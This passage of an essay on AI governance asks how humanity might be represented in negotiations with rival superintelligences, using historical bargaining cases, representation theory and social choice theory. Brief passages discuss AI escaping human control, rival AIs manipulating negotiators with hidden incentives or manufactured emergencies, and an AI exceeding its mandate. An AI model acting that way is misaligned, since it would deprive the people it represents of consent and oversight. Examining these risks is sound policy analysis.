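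After Britain voted to leave in 2016, the EU's 27 remaining members negotiated through one team, led by Michel Barnier. Britain wanted to discuss future trade alongside the terms of departure. The EU insisted on first making progress on citizens' rights, the money Britain owed and the Irish border, and Britain accepted this order on the first day of talks. British ministers also approached individual governments, with little success. Britain eventually agreed to pay a sum that its government estimated at £35–39 billion, and to accept checks on some goods moving between Great Britain and Northern Ireland so that the border with Ireland could stay open.

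Ireland, with about five million people, would have struggled to get that last concession alone. But the EU was stronger than Britain. Its economy was more than five times the size of Britain's, Britain faced a two-year deadline, and the British parliament couldn't agree on what it wanted. Britain also spoke with one official voice, which didn't help it much. The talks are therefore better evidence that a bloc can protect a small member than evidence that a weak side becomes strong by uniting.

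Gas is a clearer example of how buyers can lose by contracting separately. In 2015, the European Commission accused Gazprom of abusing its position in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. DW's *War of words over Gazprom* (2015) reports that Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said the company had raised prices by up to 40%. Its contracts also stopped customers from selling gas across borders. In a statement reproduced by the financial news site Mondo Visione, the Commission took the preliminary view that keeping the national markets apart had allowed Gazprom to charge unfair prices.

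The ban on resale lets Gazprom charge each country a different price. Suppose one country can buy gas elsewhere for 300, while its neighbour can't get any for less than 420. If neither can resell, Gazprom can charge them 300 and 420. If the first country can resell and transport costs 10, Gazprom can't charge the neighbour more than about 310, unless it is willing to lose the first country as a customer. The countries can get this benefit without a joint negotiator, as long as they have the right to trade with each other. A rival selling a technology to several human delegates could similarly charge each delegate the most that delegate would pay, if it could stop them from sharing.

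Dependence on Russian gas could also explain the high prices. *The Gazprom case*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports the Commission's claim that Gazprom charged more in countries that depended more on Russian gas. Even if those countries had negotiated together, they would have had few other suppliers. Lithuania got a discount of about a fifth in 2014 without any joint negotiation. It was about to open a terminal for gas arriving by ship, which had improved its disagreement point.

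The case ended in 2018 with a settlement that obliged Gazprom to let gas flow freely across the region (The Sofia Globe, *EC obliges Gazprom to enable free flow of gas at competitive prices*, 2018). According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, customers also gained a way to bring their prices into line with those in western Europe, and Gazprom risked a large fine if it broke the rules. But it paid no fine for its past behaviour. Kosc (2018), in *Gazprom escapes EU fine in antitrust probe over market position in CEE*, expected this to disappoint several affected countries, which had lobbied for a fine. Poland's state gas company challenged the settlement, and the General Court of the European Union (2022) rejected the challenge.

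Joint action won better terms for the future, but it took seven years, and some of the countries it was meant to help thought their representative had settled for too little. The Commission was also enforcing a law that Gazprom had to obey to sell in Europe, not really bargaining as a buyer. Humans facing a rival superintelligence could rely on such a law only if someone could enforce it.

### Three tariff deals in 2025

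In 2025, the United States imposed new tariffs on almost every country and offered to limit some of them in exchange for concessions. The EU negotiated for its 27 member countries, while Britain and Switzerland, which aren't members, each negotiated alone.

The British terms appear in the White House's *Implementing the General Terms of the U.S.-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* (2025) and the UK government's *Update on the UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal* (2025). The EU terms are in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), and the Swiss terms are in the White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States* (2025), which also covers Liechtenstein.

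| | Britain | European Union | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 | full text in August 2025 | November 2025 |
| US tariff on most goods | 10% on top of the ordinary tariff | 15%, or the ordinary tariff if higher | 15%, or the ordinary tariff if higher |
| Main concessions | duty-free quotas for 13,000 tonnes of beef and 1.4 billion litres of ethanol | no tariffs on US industrial goods, $750 billion of energy purchases and $600 billion of investment through 2028 | no tariffs on US industrial goods, $200 billion of investment over five years |

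At first sight, Britain did best by going alone, and Switzerland did as well as the EU. Neither impression survives a closer look.

Britain's 10% was the minimum that the United States charged everyone, not a reward for good negotiating. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* explains that the higher "reciprocal" tariffs targeted 57 trading partners because of their trade surpluses with the United States. Britain wasn't one of them. Britain's rate also isn't always lower than the EU's. On a product with an ordinary tariff of 12%, a British exporter would pay 22% and an EU exporter 15%.

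Britain did get the US tariff on its cars cut from 27.5% to 10%, but only for the first 100,000 each year. The EU got a 15% rate on all its cars. Britain's average rate is lower than the EU's if it sells fewer than 140,000 cars a year in the United States, and higher if it sells more. The EU sells several times that number, so Britain's quota would have been nearly useless to it. A small party can sometimes get generous terms because the other side gives up little by granting them, and it would lose this advantage by joining a large bloc.

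Switzerland paid heavily for its 15% tariff. It first faced a 39% tariff for more than three months, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *US-Switzerland-Liechtenstein Framework Announced to Lower Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025) notes. It also promised investment worth about $22,000 per Swiss resident, compared with about $1,300 per EU resident, or $3,000 if the EU's energy purchases are included. However, neither promise is firm. The EU text states only that companies are expected to invest, and the Swiss document, which isn't legally binding, states only that Switzerland intends to encourage and facilitate investment. Some of the money would have gone to the US anyway.

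The United States was mainly complaining about trade deficits, so being small and negotiating alone may not explain Switzerland's 39% tariff. The US goods deficit with Switzerland and Liechtenstein was $38.5 billion in 2024, according to the White House's *The United States, Switzerland, and Liechtenstein Reach a Historic Trade Deal* (2025). That is very large for two countries with about nine million people between them. Size and negotiating strength also can't explain why Liechtenstein, which has only about 40,000 people and belongs to the same customs area as Switzerland, faced a tariff of just 15%.

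The EU also had a threat that the other two lacked. It adopted retaliatory tariffs in July 2025 and suspended them in August after reaching its deal, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU, US publish Joint Statement on transatlantic trade and investment*. A bloc of 27 countries is large enough for that threat to matter, but it also has more to lose from a trade war. The same article values the EU-US economic relationship at €1.6 trillion a year. The EU also relied on American military protection, which unity on trade could not replace.

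The order of the deals resembles the 10-6-1 example, in which a rival gives the first signer good terms and the last one bad terms. The White House said the British deal "sets the tone for other trading partners". But trade balances predict the same ranking, so the pattern is not evidence that the United States planned it.

None of the three could rely on the terms for long. The Supreme Court struck down the April 2025 duties in February 2026, and the administration replaced them in July with duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners, according to Main Street Independent's *Trump administration plans second tariff step over industrial subsidies* (2026). Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) describes a further round proposed in November, and the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trumps Handelspolitik* (2026) gives the planned rate as 15% for the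 affected EU products. The EU had to defend its position again even though it had negotiated as a bloc.

### From stronger humans to superintelligences

In each of these cases, the stronger side wanted something that was easier to get by agreement than by force. The United States preferred paying for land to fighting for it, and Gazprom needed customers. The weaker parties had bargaining power only for this reason, whether they negotiated as one or as many. A superintelligence might find taking things by force much easier than any human government has. If so, the cases would apply only to the early period in which rival superintelligences still depend on human cooperation.

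The gap in understanding between the two sides was also small. Tecumseh saw what Harrison was doing, and the signers could hear the clause that rewarded three nations if a fourth sold its land. A superintelligence could set up incentives that no human would notice until it was too late. Harrison also had to bring people to a fort and spend days in council with them, whereas a rival superintelligence could run thousands of such conversations at once. Human history therefore probably understates the danger of separate negotiations for people who have to face superintelligences themselves.

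An aligned representative could make up for humans' weaker understanding but not for their lack of strength, so the best analogy depends on the representative's resources. If humans had an aligned superintelligence with a large share of the world's computing power, the negotiations would look more like those between the United States and the EU, where each side could hurt the other. If their AI had excellent judgement but almost no resources, they would be closer to Tecumseh's position.

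Promises in these cases are harder to compare with those AIs might make. The weaker parties had no reliable way to hold the stronger ones to an agreement, and the terms often changed when the balance of power did. AIs that could prove their commitments would remove that problem, which Native nations never overcame, but people without an aligned AI to check the proofs would still have to trust a rival or another country to check them.

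The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Fort Wayne and New Echota are famous because they ended in disaster. A group so united that nobody tried to divide it would leave much less of a record, as would a small people who got good terms alone because they had little that anyone wanted.

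## By what right could one AI, or several, speak for humanity?

The twenty Cherokee who signed the Treaty of New Echota had no authority to sell their nation's land. A superintelligent AI could get humans a far better deal and still have no right to accept it for them. That should worry even people who care only about results, because humans who never agreed to a deal have less reason to keep it, and a rival AI that expects them to break it will offer less.

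### What makes someone a representative

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four kinds of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. A parliament with the same share of women as the country represents it descriptively, and a flag represents it symbolically, but neither kind of representation gives anyone the right to sign a treaty for the country.

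Formalistic representation consists of the arrangements for authorisation, which is how the representative gets the right to act, and accountability, which is how people can question, punish or remove it. Substantive representation concerns what the representative does. An article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, also titled *Political Representation*, defines it as acting in people's interest while responding to their wishes. On that definition, a representative should be neither an independent expert nor a mere messenger.

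A representative can do well by one standard and badly by another. A court-appointed guardian may look after a child's interests well, although the child didn't choose the guardian and can't dismiss them. A politician may win a fair election and still be corrupt.

An AI aligned with all of humanity would resemble the guardian. Alignment concerns how the AI acts, but doesn't settle who appointed it or who can remove it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part at which stage and whether their input changes anything.

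Many people may already distinguish between thinking an AI would make good decisions for them and giving it the authority to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports on discussions that the organisation held in more than 70 countries in 2025. 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The two questions are too different for a strict comparison.

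### Hobbes and Rousseau

Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for a single representative in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). A crowd has as many wills as members, so it can't promise or decide anything. Hobbes argues that it becomes one person only when one representative acts for it with every member's consent, so its unity comes from the representative. On this view, there is no single "humanity" whose wishes an AI could get right or wrong until a representative is appointed, and two AIs with separate mandates would represent two different peoples.

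In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes allows the representative to be either one man or an assembly. Several AIs could therefore qualify if they voted on each decision under a joint mandate, but not if each were free to make its own deals.

The people Hobbes's representative acts for have authorised its actions in advance, so they can't accuse it of wronging them. Anyone who voted against it must either submit or return to the state of war that the others have just left. Pitkin objected that this gives the representative new rights and puts all the new obligations on the people it represents. Hobbes had lived through a civil war and thought that almost any common authority was better than another civil war. People facing hostile superintelligences might well feel the same.

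Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people can hand their power to someone else, but not their will. He considered deputies mere agents who can settle nothing for good, and any law the people haven't ratified in person void. By this standard, an AI could negotiate for humanity, but humanity would have to vote on any agreement before it took effect.

A world referendum is less absurd than it sounds. Hatfield and Trueblood (2020) point out in *SETI and Democracy* that about 615 million people voted in India's 2019 election. A world referendum with the same turnout rate would be roughly six times as large. But the Indian election took more than five weeks, and a rival superintelligence could do a great deal in that time.

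Voters would also have to know what they were approving. If only a superintelligence could understand the deal, voters would have to rely on their agent's account of it to judge their agent's work. In both endings of *AI 2027*, governments approve a treaty without knowing what it actually does. A popular vote held under those conditions would formally meet Rousseau's requirement but give people no control. The vote would mean more if a second AI, which had no part in the negotiation, could explain the draft to them.

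### Appointing and dismissing a single representative

Hobbes wanted every member of a group to consent to its representative, but nobody will get that consent from eight billion people. Some smaller body would have to appoint the AI representative, and by default that would be whoever built it. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, observes that a small number of private actors now hold the power to write a leading model's values.

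The United Nations is the obvious alternative, but its members range from democracies to dictatorships. It also gives each country one vote in the General Assembly, so a two-thirds majority could in theory represent less than a tenth of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would give India and China together more than a third of them. *Absolute Prioritization of Planetary Protection, Safety, and Avoiding Imperialism* (2019) raises the same problem for messages to other civilisations. It finds no ready way to choose a spokesperson for Earth, or to weigh Earth's many voices when some people are so much richer than others.

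Giving people the power to dismiss their representative is even harder. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to revoke their consent once a system is running. But the more easily people can overrule their representative, the less a rival can rely on its promises.

One partial answer is that humans could replace their AI representative, as a new government can replace its ambassadors. But the treaties ambassadors sign usually remain in force after they are replaced, and humans could similarly be unable to undo what their AI had signed. They could then hold it accountable only before the deal, when they have the least evidence about how the deal will turn out. After a values handshake, there would be no representative left to dismiss, because it would have merged into the successor.

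### People who lose the vote

Whatever the majority wants, some people will object. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this was a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles would govern the model even when its users had disagreed with them.

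Nobody could opt out of a deal made for all of humanity, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's principles can use another chatbot. Suppose a rival AI offers everyone great wealth in exchange for the Arctic. Most people would lose little by accepting, but the four million or so who live there would lose their homes. A single representative that added up everyone's gains and losses might take the offer, much as a joint union can sacrifice one group of workers to benefit the rest.

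A veto for every minority would prevent this, but it would also let any small group block a deal that everyone else needed. A fixed list of things that the representative may never trade away would be less drastic. People could agree on the list before the talks, and it might help the representative, since a negotiator who provably can't give something up is harder to pressure. But a majority would presumably write the list, and a group left out of it could not appeal unless a court could overrule the representative.

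### People who aren't born yet

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that no generation has the right to bind the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that laws and constitutions should expire after about 19 years, when most of the adults who had accepted them would be dead. A deal that divides up space could last for billions of years. In the 2026 scenario, an AI permanently enforces each party's share, even though almost everyone the deal affects has not yet been born when the leaders agree to it.

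The natural remedy is a clause that lets later generations reopen the deal, but the other side could use it too. The United States came back to Native nations for new terms whenever it had grown stronger, and a rival that grew faster than humanity would do the same. Future people might therefore prefer a permanent deal, even one they never agreed to. Whether they would be better off with one depends on which side is likely to gain strength, and the signers would have to guess that.

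A better compromise might be to fix humanity's total share in the deal and leave open how humans divide it. Rivals would have no obvious reason to care whether Brazil or Japan received a particular galaxy. Later generations could then revise the division, as long as nobody had built the first generation's choices into the AI that enforced the deal.

### Whoever controls the representative

A single representative would hold everything humanity had won, so whoever controlled the representative would control all of it. If ten delegates each held an equal share, someone who controlled one would control a tenth.

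A single representative for humanity would attract more effort to seize control of it than any one of several would. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the widespread belief that the first country to build a superintelligence could dominate the world. They argue that such a decisive advantage could replace the present system, in which no state rules the others, with a hierarchy. If the AI escaped human control, it might be at the top. Appointing a single representative would deliberately create a position at the top, and countries might race to control it just as they might race to build the AI.

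A committee that directed the AI could take control without an obvious coup by keeping the official goal, the benefit of humanity, and making small decisions about what the words meant. The committee in *AI 2027*, for example, could decide that "everyone" meant Americans.

A single AI would, however, be easier to inspect than many. Inspectors from every country could check the same set of instructions. With a hundred delegates, they would have to check a hundred sets and every deal between the delegates. A rule in the single AI's instructions that plainly favoured one group would also be hard to defend in public, which might push the instructions towards something simple, such as equal shares for everyone. But inspection protects people only if the inspectors can understand the AI and someone can act on what they find.

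### Who would have a delegate

Separate delegates look much better for people who live in democracies. An elected government could instruct its delegate under existing laws, and voters could remove that government. No new world institution would be needed.

Most people don't live in a country that could build such an AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes computing power, data and talent as heavily concentrated. In an August 2026 essay, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites a forecast in which even Europe has only 5% of the world's computing power and one leading laboratory. If the European Union, with 450 million people, struggled to field a competitive delegate, a smaller, poorer country such as Bolivia would have little chance.

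A country without a delegate might ask a stronger one to look after its interests. In the 1760s, British politicians defended a similar arrangement by arguing that Parliament "virtually" represented the American colonists, who couldn't vote for it, but the colonists rejected this argument. Elara-3 represents America's allies in much the same way when it divides up space without their knowledge.

A national delegate wouldn't help everyone in the country either. A dictator's delegate would answer to the dictator. Democracies might also become less responsive. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service, and they would need all three much less if AIs could supply them.

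A firm's delegate would answer to its owners and perhaps its largest customers. Firms have tried to give their users a say. From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let users vote on some of its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In the last vote, 88% of voters opposed changes that included abolishing the votes, but fewer than 1% of users took part, and Facebook made the changes. Frazier blames the failure on low turnout, though the threshold was about 300 million voters, more than most democracies have.

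Several million people have no nationality, so no state would have a duty to speak for them. People not yet born would have no delegate either. A single representative could at least be instructed to take both groups into account, though neither group could check whether it did.

Separate delegates would also make decisions for people they don't represent. In the 10-6-1 example, A's signature harms the other two delegates, whose principals never chose A. The right to act for your own people doesn't include a right to impose losses on everyone else, and deals with a superintelligence could easily impose such losses.

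### Who may answer a signal from space?

Astronomers have argued about a version of this problem for decades. If the search for extraterrestrial intelligence found a signal, someone would have to decide whether to reply. In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a declaration of principles for such a discovery, asking scientists not to reply before "appropriate international consultations" and leaving the procedures for these to a separate agreement. The Academy drafted a supplement on replies in 1995, took both documents to a UN committee in 2000 and shortened the declaration in 2010.

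The seventh principle of the International Academy of Astronautics' latest *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) is that scientists should not reply to an extraterrestrial signal until consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies have finished. In a press release, the Academy (2026) describes the reply as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. But it has again left the procedures to a separate agreement, as it first did in 1989.

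Few people helped shape the new text. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that about 15% of the Academy's SETI committee commented on one draft. They then invited more than 350 people to comment on the next draft, and 30 responded. The press release states that the process "involved" more than 350 researchers and practitioners.

The reply clause caused the most trouble. A 2024 draft made it stricter than the 2010 version, a draft from August 2025 offered looser wording, and the next draft, in September, again ruled out any reply before the consultations ended. The Academy claims only to guide its own profession. It didn't ask governments or other organisations to sign, and it has no way to punish anyone who ignores its guidance.

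The declaration also doesn't cover messages that people send before they have heard from anyone, which astronomers call METI. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that no policy limits these messages. It objects that the senders don't have the consent of most humans and can't take responsibility for effects that may come hundreds or thousands of years later.

Three people designed the plaques for the Pioneer spacecraft in three weeks, and about four wrote the radio message that the Arecibo telescope sent in 1974. A committee of six spent about a year on the records for the Voyager spacecraft, and NASA vetoed some of its choices. Later projects involved many more people. In 2008, half a million users of the social network Bebo helped choose messages to send towards the planet Gliese 581c, but the organisers had already decided to transmit.

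Douglas Vakoch, who heads METI International, argues that sending a message to extraterrestrials tests whether anyone will answer. Other supporters say that our technology has already revealed our presence, as *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) explains. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) describes opponents ranging from those who only want careful wording to those who consider any message potentially catastrophic. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) calls for a moratorium on messaging until there is international consensus.

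The side that favors silence is at a disadvantage in this dispute, because any group with a transmitter can send a message without the others' agreement. Suppose 20 groups could transmit, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that transmitting is safe. The chance that at least one of them transmits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Separate delegates would create the same problem if any one of them could make a deal that harmed everybody.

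Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned a survey of 2,000 British adults on how humanity should decide on a reply. Only 11% chose a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who discuss an issue and make recommendations. Hatfield and Trueblood concluded that the public was happy for scientists to have a key role. They propose a team of scientists nominated by large regions rather than individual countries. The team would consult polls and take advice from citizens' assemblies. They think the process should be settled in advance because some decisions about contact would have to be made very quickly.

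The precedent is discouraging for AI. Since 1989, nobody has agreed on a procedure for sending a reply to a distant star, even though the conditions are easier than they would be for AI. A reply would take years to arrive, so humanity would have time for a long debate, and hardly anyone would gain by replying first. In bargaining among AIs, the first delegate to sign with a rival might get the best terms.

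### Attempts to give AI a public mandate

AI companies and charities have consulted the public about AI many times. The largest trials differed in what they asked:

| Who ran it | Who took part | What they were asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | about 1,000 Americans | principles for a chatbot |
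| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | more than 1,000 people each time | how generative AI should behave |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | which chatbot answers they preferred |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries | hopes, fears and priorities for AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | how they use AI and hope to use it |

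The 2023 experiment went furthest in one respect, because Anthropic trained a model on the principles the public supplied. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the process, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard one. But the company didn't give the public control. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, with advice from some outside experts and Claude itself.

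OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the limits of such exercises. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rules for its models. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and rejected or postponed others. All the participants could read English, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them. It also warned that a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy, and that the public was less likely to change higher-ranking rules. For a representative of humanity, those rules would presumably include the ones that state what it may never trade away.

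All of this still involves only a tiny fraction of humanity. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* announces a collection of case studies on more than 80 public processes about AI from the past five years, which together had over 200,000 participants, or about one person in 40,000. Larger numbers wouldn't necessarily amount to a mandate. India's AI summit in 2026 recorded 600,000 participants, but Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) reports complaints that companies had captured it and that it had physically excluded civil society groups.

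None of the trials in the table asked people whether an AI should negotiate for them, and the organisers or their partners decided what to do with the answers. Several recent proposals would give the public more power. Frazier suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by laboratories, researchers and petitioners, and a company would have to use one of the three to win federal contracts. This could give an American delegate a real mandate from Americans, but people in other countries would have no vote.

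*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) and Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* both look beyond one country. Davies asks for public participation to be part of the UN's new talks on AI. The first round of those talks was in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

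In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, that would help rival countries trust each other enough to slow AI development. They compare these countries to hunters who will keep working together only if each believes the others won't wander off. An assembly that all sides trusted could also appoint a single representative or approve its instructions, though they don't propose this.

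The most ambitious proposal, in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), is to collect a "will of humanity" that powerful institutions and AIs could follow. The paper leaves open how to combine billions of conflicting wishes into one decision.

### When there is no time to ask

In the same August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore argues for starting with an imperfect mandate. AI companies could use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies around the world would eventually confirm or replace it. If time ran out before then, there would at least be a draft.

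Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. Many people don't use chatbots, and the chatbots might distort what their users told them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found some of 25 leading models were more secular or more individualist than any society in an 88-country survey. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion of women.

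That works for a constitution because people can amend it, but it works much less well for a deal with a superintelligence if nobody can reopen it. If women had been left out of a permanent treaty, winning the vote later wouldn't have helped them change it.

The law has rules for people who act for others without permission. In many countries, you may repair an absent neighbour's roof after a storm and charge them for it. A ship's captain who can't reach the owner of a rotting cargo may sell it. These powers cover only what can't wait, and they end when the owner can decide. Similarly, an AI with an emergency mandate could agree to a ceasefire but leave the division of the galaxies until people had time to discuss it.

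The rivals might not accept that. In the 2026 scenario, they want their share of space in return for peace, so Elara-3 couldn't have postponed that part of the deal and kept the rest. A representative in this position would have to choose between exceeding its mandate and risking a war. I think most people would want it to take the deal if it was right about the danger, but they would have only its word for that, or the word of the few officials it reported to.

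People can still settle some things before a crisis. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that an assembly is too slow to manage a crisis but could set the limits of emergency action in advance and review it afterwards. Similarly, no country would hold a referendum before launching nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers have all decided in peacetime who may order a launch.

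Without such rules, those already in charge will probably decide. Hatfield and Trueblood used the Covid-19 pandemic as an analogy for first contact and found that politicians in Britain kept control of the main decisions, with little public demand for a direct say. That might be tolerable for a temporary lockdown, but it is harder to accept for a permanent deal. Emergency powers over such a deal would also give a rival a reason to create an emergency, since it could then negotiate with a few frightened people instead of everyone.

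## What would a single representative be told to want?

Even if everyone accepted one AI's right to speak for humanity, someone would still have to tell it what to aim for. To choose between offers, it would need a single ranking of the possible deals, but people would rank them differently. Some would trade every other planet for a firm guarantee of Earth's safety, while others would accept more danger in return for a share of the galaxy. It is hard to combine such different preferences into one ranking.

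### Why a majority may have no ranking

The obvious method is to let a majority decide between each pair of offers. Suppose three factions of equal size rank four deals from best to worst:

| Faction | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, D, C |
| 3 | C, B, A, D |

Deal D is the same as A except that the rival keeps a little more, so all three factions prefer A to D.

The representative has provisionally agreed to A. The rival offers B, which factions 2 and 3 prefer, so the representative switches. It switches again when the rival offers C, which factions 1 and 3 prefer to B, and again when the rival offers D, which factions 1 and 2 prefer to C. Two-thirds of humanity approved of each switch, but everybody likes D less than A. The rival can now repeat the process starting from D.

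The representative could rule out D by refusing any deal that everyone likes less than an earlier one. It still wouldn't know what to hold out for, because majorities prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that a group with such a cycle can choose differently depending on the order in which it considers the options. A rival that controlled the order of its offers could therefore get whichever of the three it liked best.

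The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of trouble. Arrow looked for a method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking that would meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
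- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No method meets all five conditions. The last is the most tempting to drop, but without it, adding a deal that nobody would choose can change which deal wins, and a rival can add as many deals as it likes. This can happen, for example, if people give four points to their favourite deal, three to the next and so on.

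Arrow's methods use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Arrow left out how strongly people feel because there seemed to be no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. But a negotiator needs some measure of strength. A representative that knew only that humanity preferred peace to war wouldn't know how much to concede for peace. The Nash bargaining solution also needs a number for each party's gain, because it multiplies the gains together.

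### Adding people up

Harsanyi, who also found the joint-bargaining paradox, offered a more hopeful result in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). His approach measures strength of preference through gambles. If you think a compromise is exactly as good as a 60% chance of your favourite outcome and a 40% chance of your least favourite, then the compromise is worth 60 to you on a scale from 0 to 100.

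Harsanyi assumed that each person and whoever decides for the group have consistent preferences over gambles, and that the decider is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The decider must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, which are numbers revealed by their preferences over gambles. These assumptions allow a weight to be zero or even negative. d’Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, explain that every weight is positive under a stronger condition, which requires the decider to prefer an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects.

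Some people reject the assumption about gambles. Suppose there is one dose of a life-saving drug and two people need it equally. A sum with equal weights gives the same score to tossing a coin as to handing the dose to one of them, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues instead that intuitions about equality are less trustworthy than Harsanyi's assumptions, so nobody should add a separate term for equality to an AI's goals.

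A bigger problem for a representative is that Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose Alice cares most about guarantees for Earth, Bob cares most about space, and a rival offers three deals:

| | Earth deal | Compromise | Space deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Sum | 100 | **120** | 100 |
| Sum with Bob's numbers tripled | 100 | 240 | **300** |
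| Sum with Alice's numbers tripled | **300** | 240 | 100 |

Tripling Bob's numbers doesn't change any of his preferences, even between gambles, just as switching from yards to feet doesn't change the length of a room. But it does change which deal wins, so giving Alice and Bob "equal weight" means nothing until someone has put their utilities on a common scale. The economist Amartya Sen made much the same objection. d'Aspremont and Mongin prove that the weights must be equal if swapping people's utilities doesn't affect the ranking, but this condition is only fair if the utilities are already on a common scale.

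Economists still disagree about how much the theorem achieves. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend it against Sen. They assume an independent way to judge riskless outcomes by the sum of people's utilities, and show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted version of that sum. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, finds that the weights can often be distinguished from the utilities if preferences don't follow the standard theory of gambles. That could reveal which weights a decider is using, but wouldn't settle which it should use.

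A rival could exploit the natural fix, which is to give everyone a scale from 0 for their worst option to 100 for their best, as in the first two rows of the table. Suppose the rival adds a threat that horrifies Bob, at −900 on his old scale, but that Alice thinks is no worse than the space deal. The threat becomes the 0 on Bob's new scale, so the Earth deal is now worth 90 to him, the compromise 96 and the space deal 100. Alice's numbers stay the same. The sums become 190 for the Earth deal, 156 for the compromise and 100 for the space deal, so the Earth deal wins and the rival keeps more of space without having to carry out its threat.

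### When the principals disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each choice is to lead to each outcome. Governments would probably disagree about whether a rival was bluffing, for example. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that when beliefs differ this way, there may be no fixed set of weights that serves the principals efficiently. Here, a plan is efficient if no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs.

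In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut a cake in half for them to share or give all of it to one of them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, they get 20 each. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

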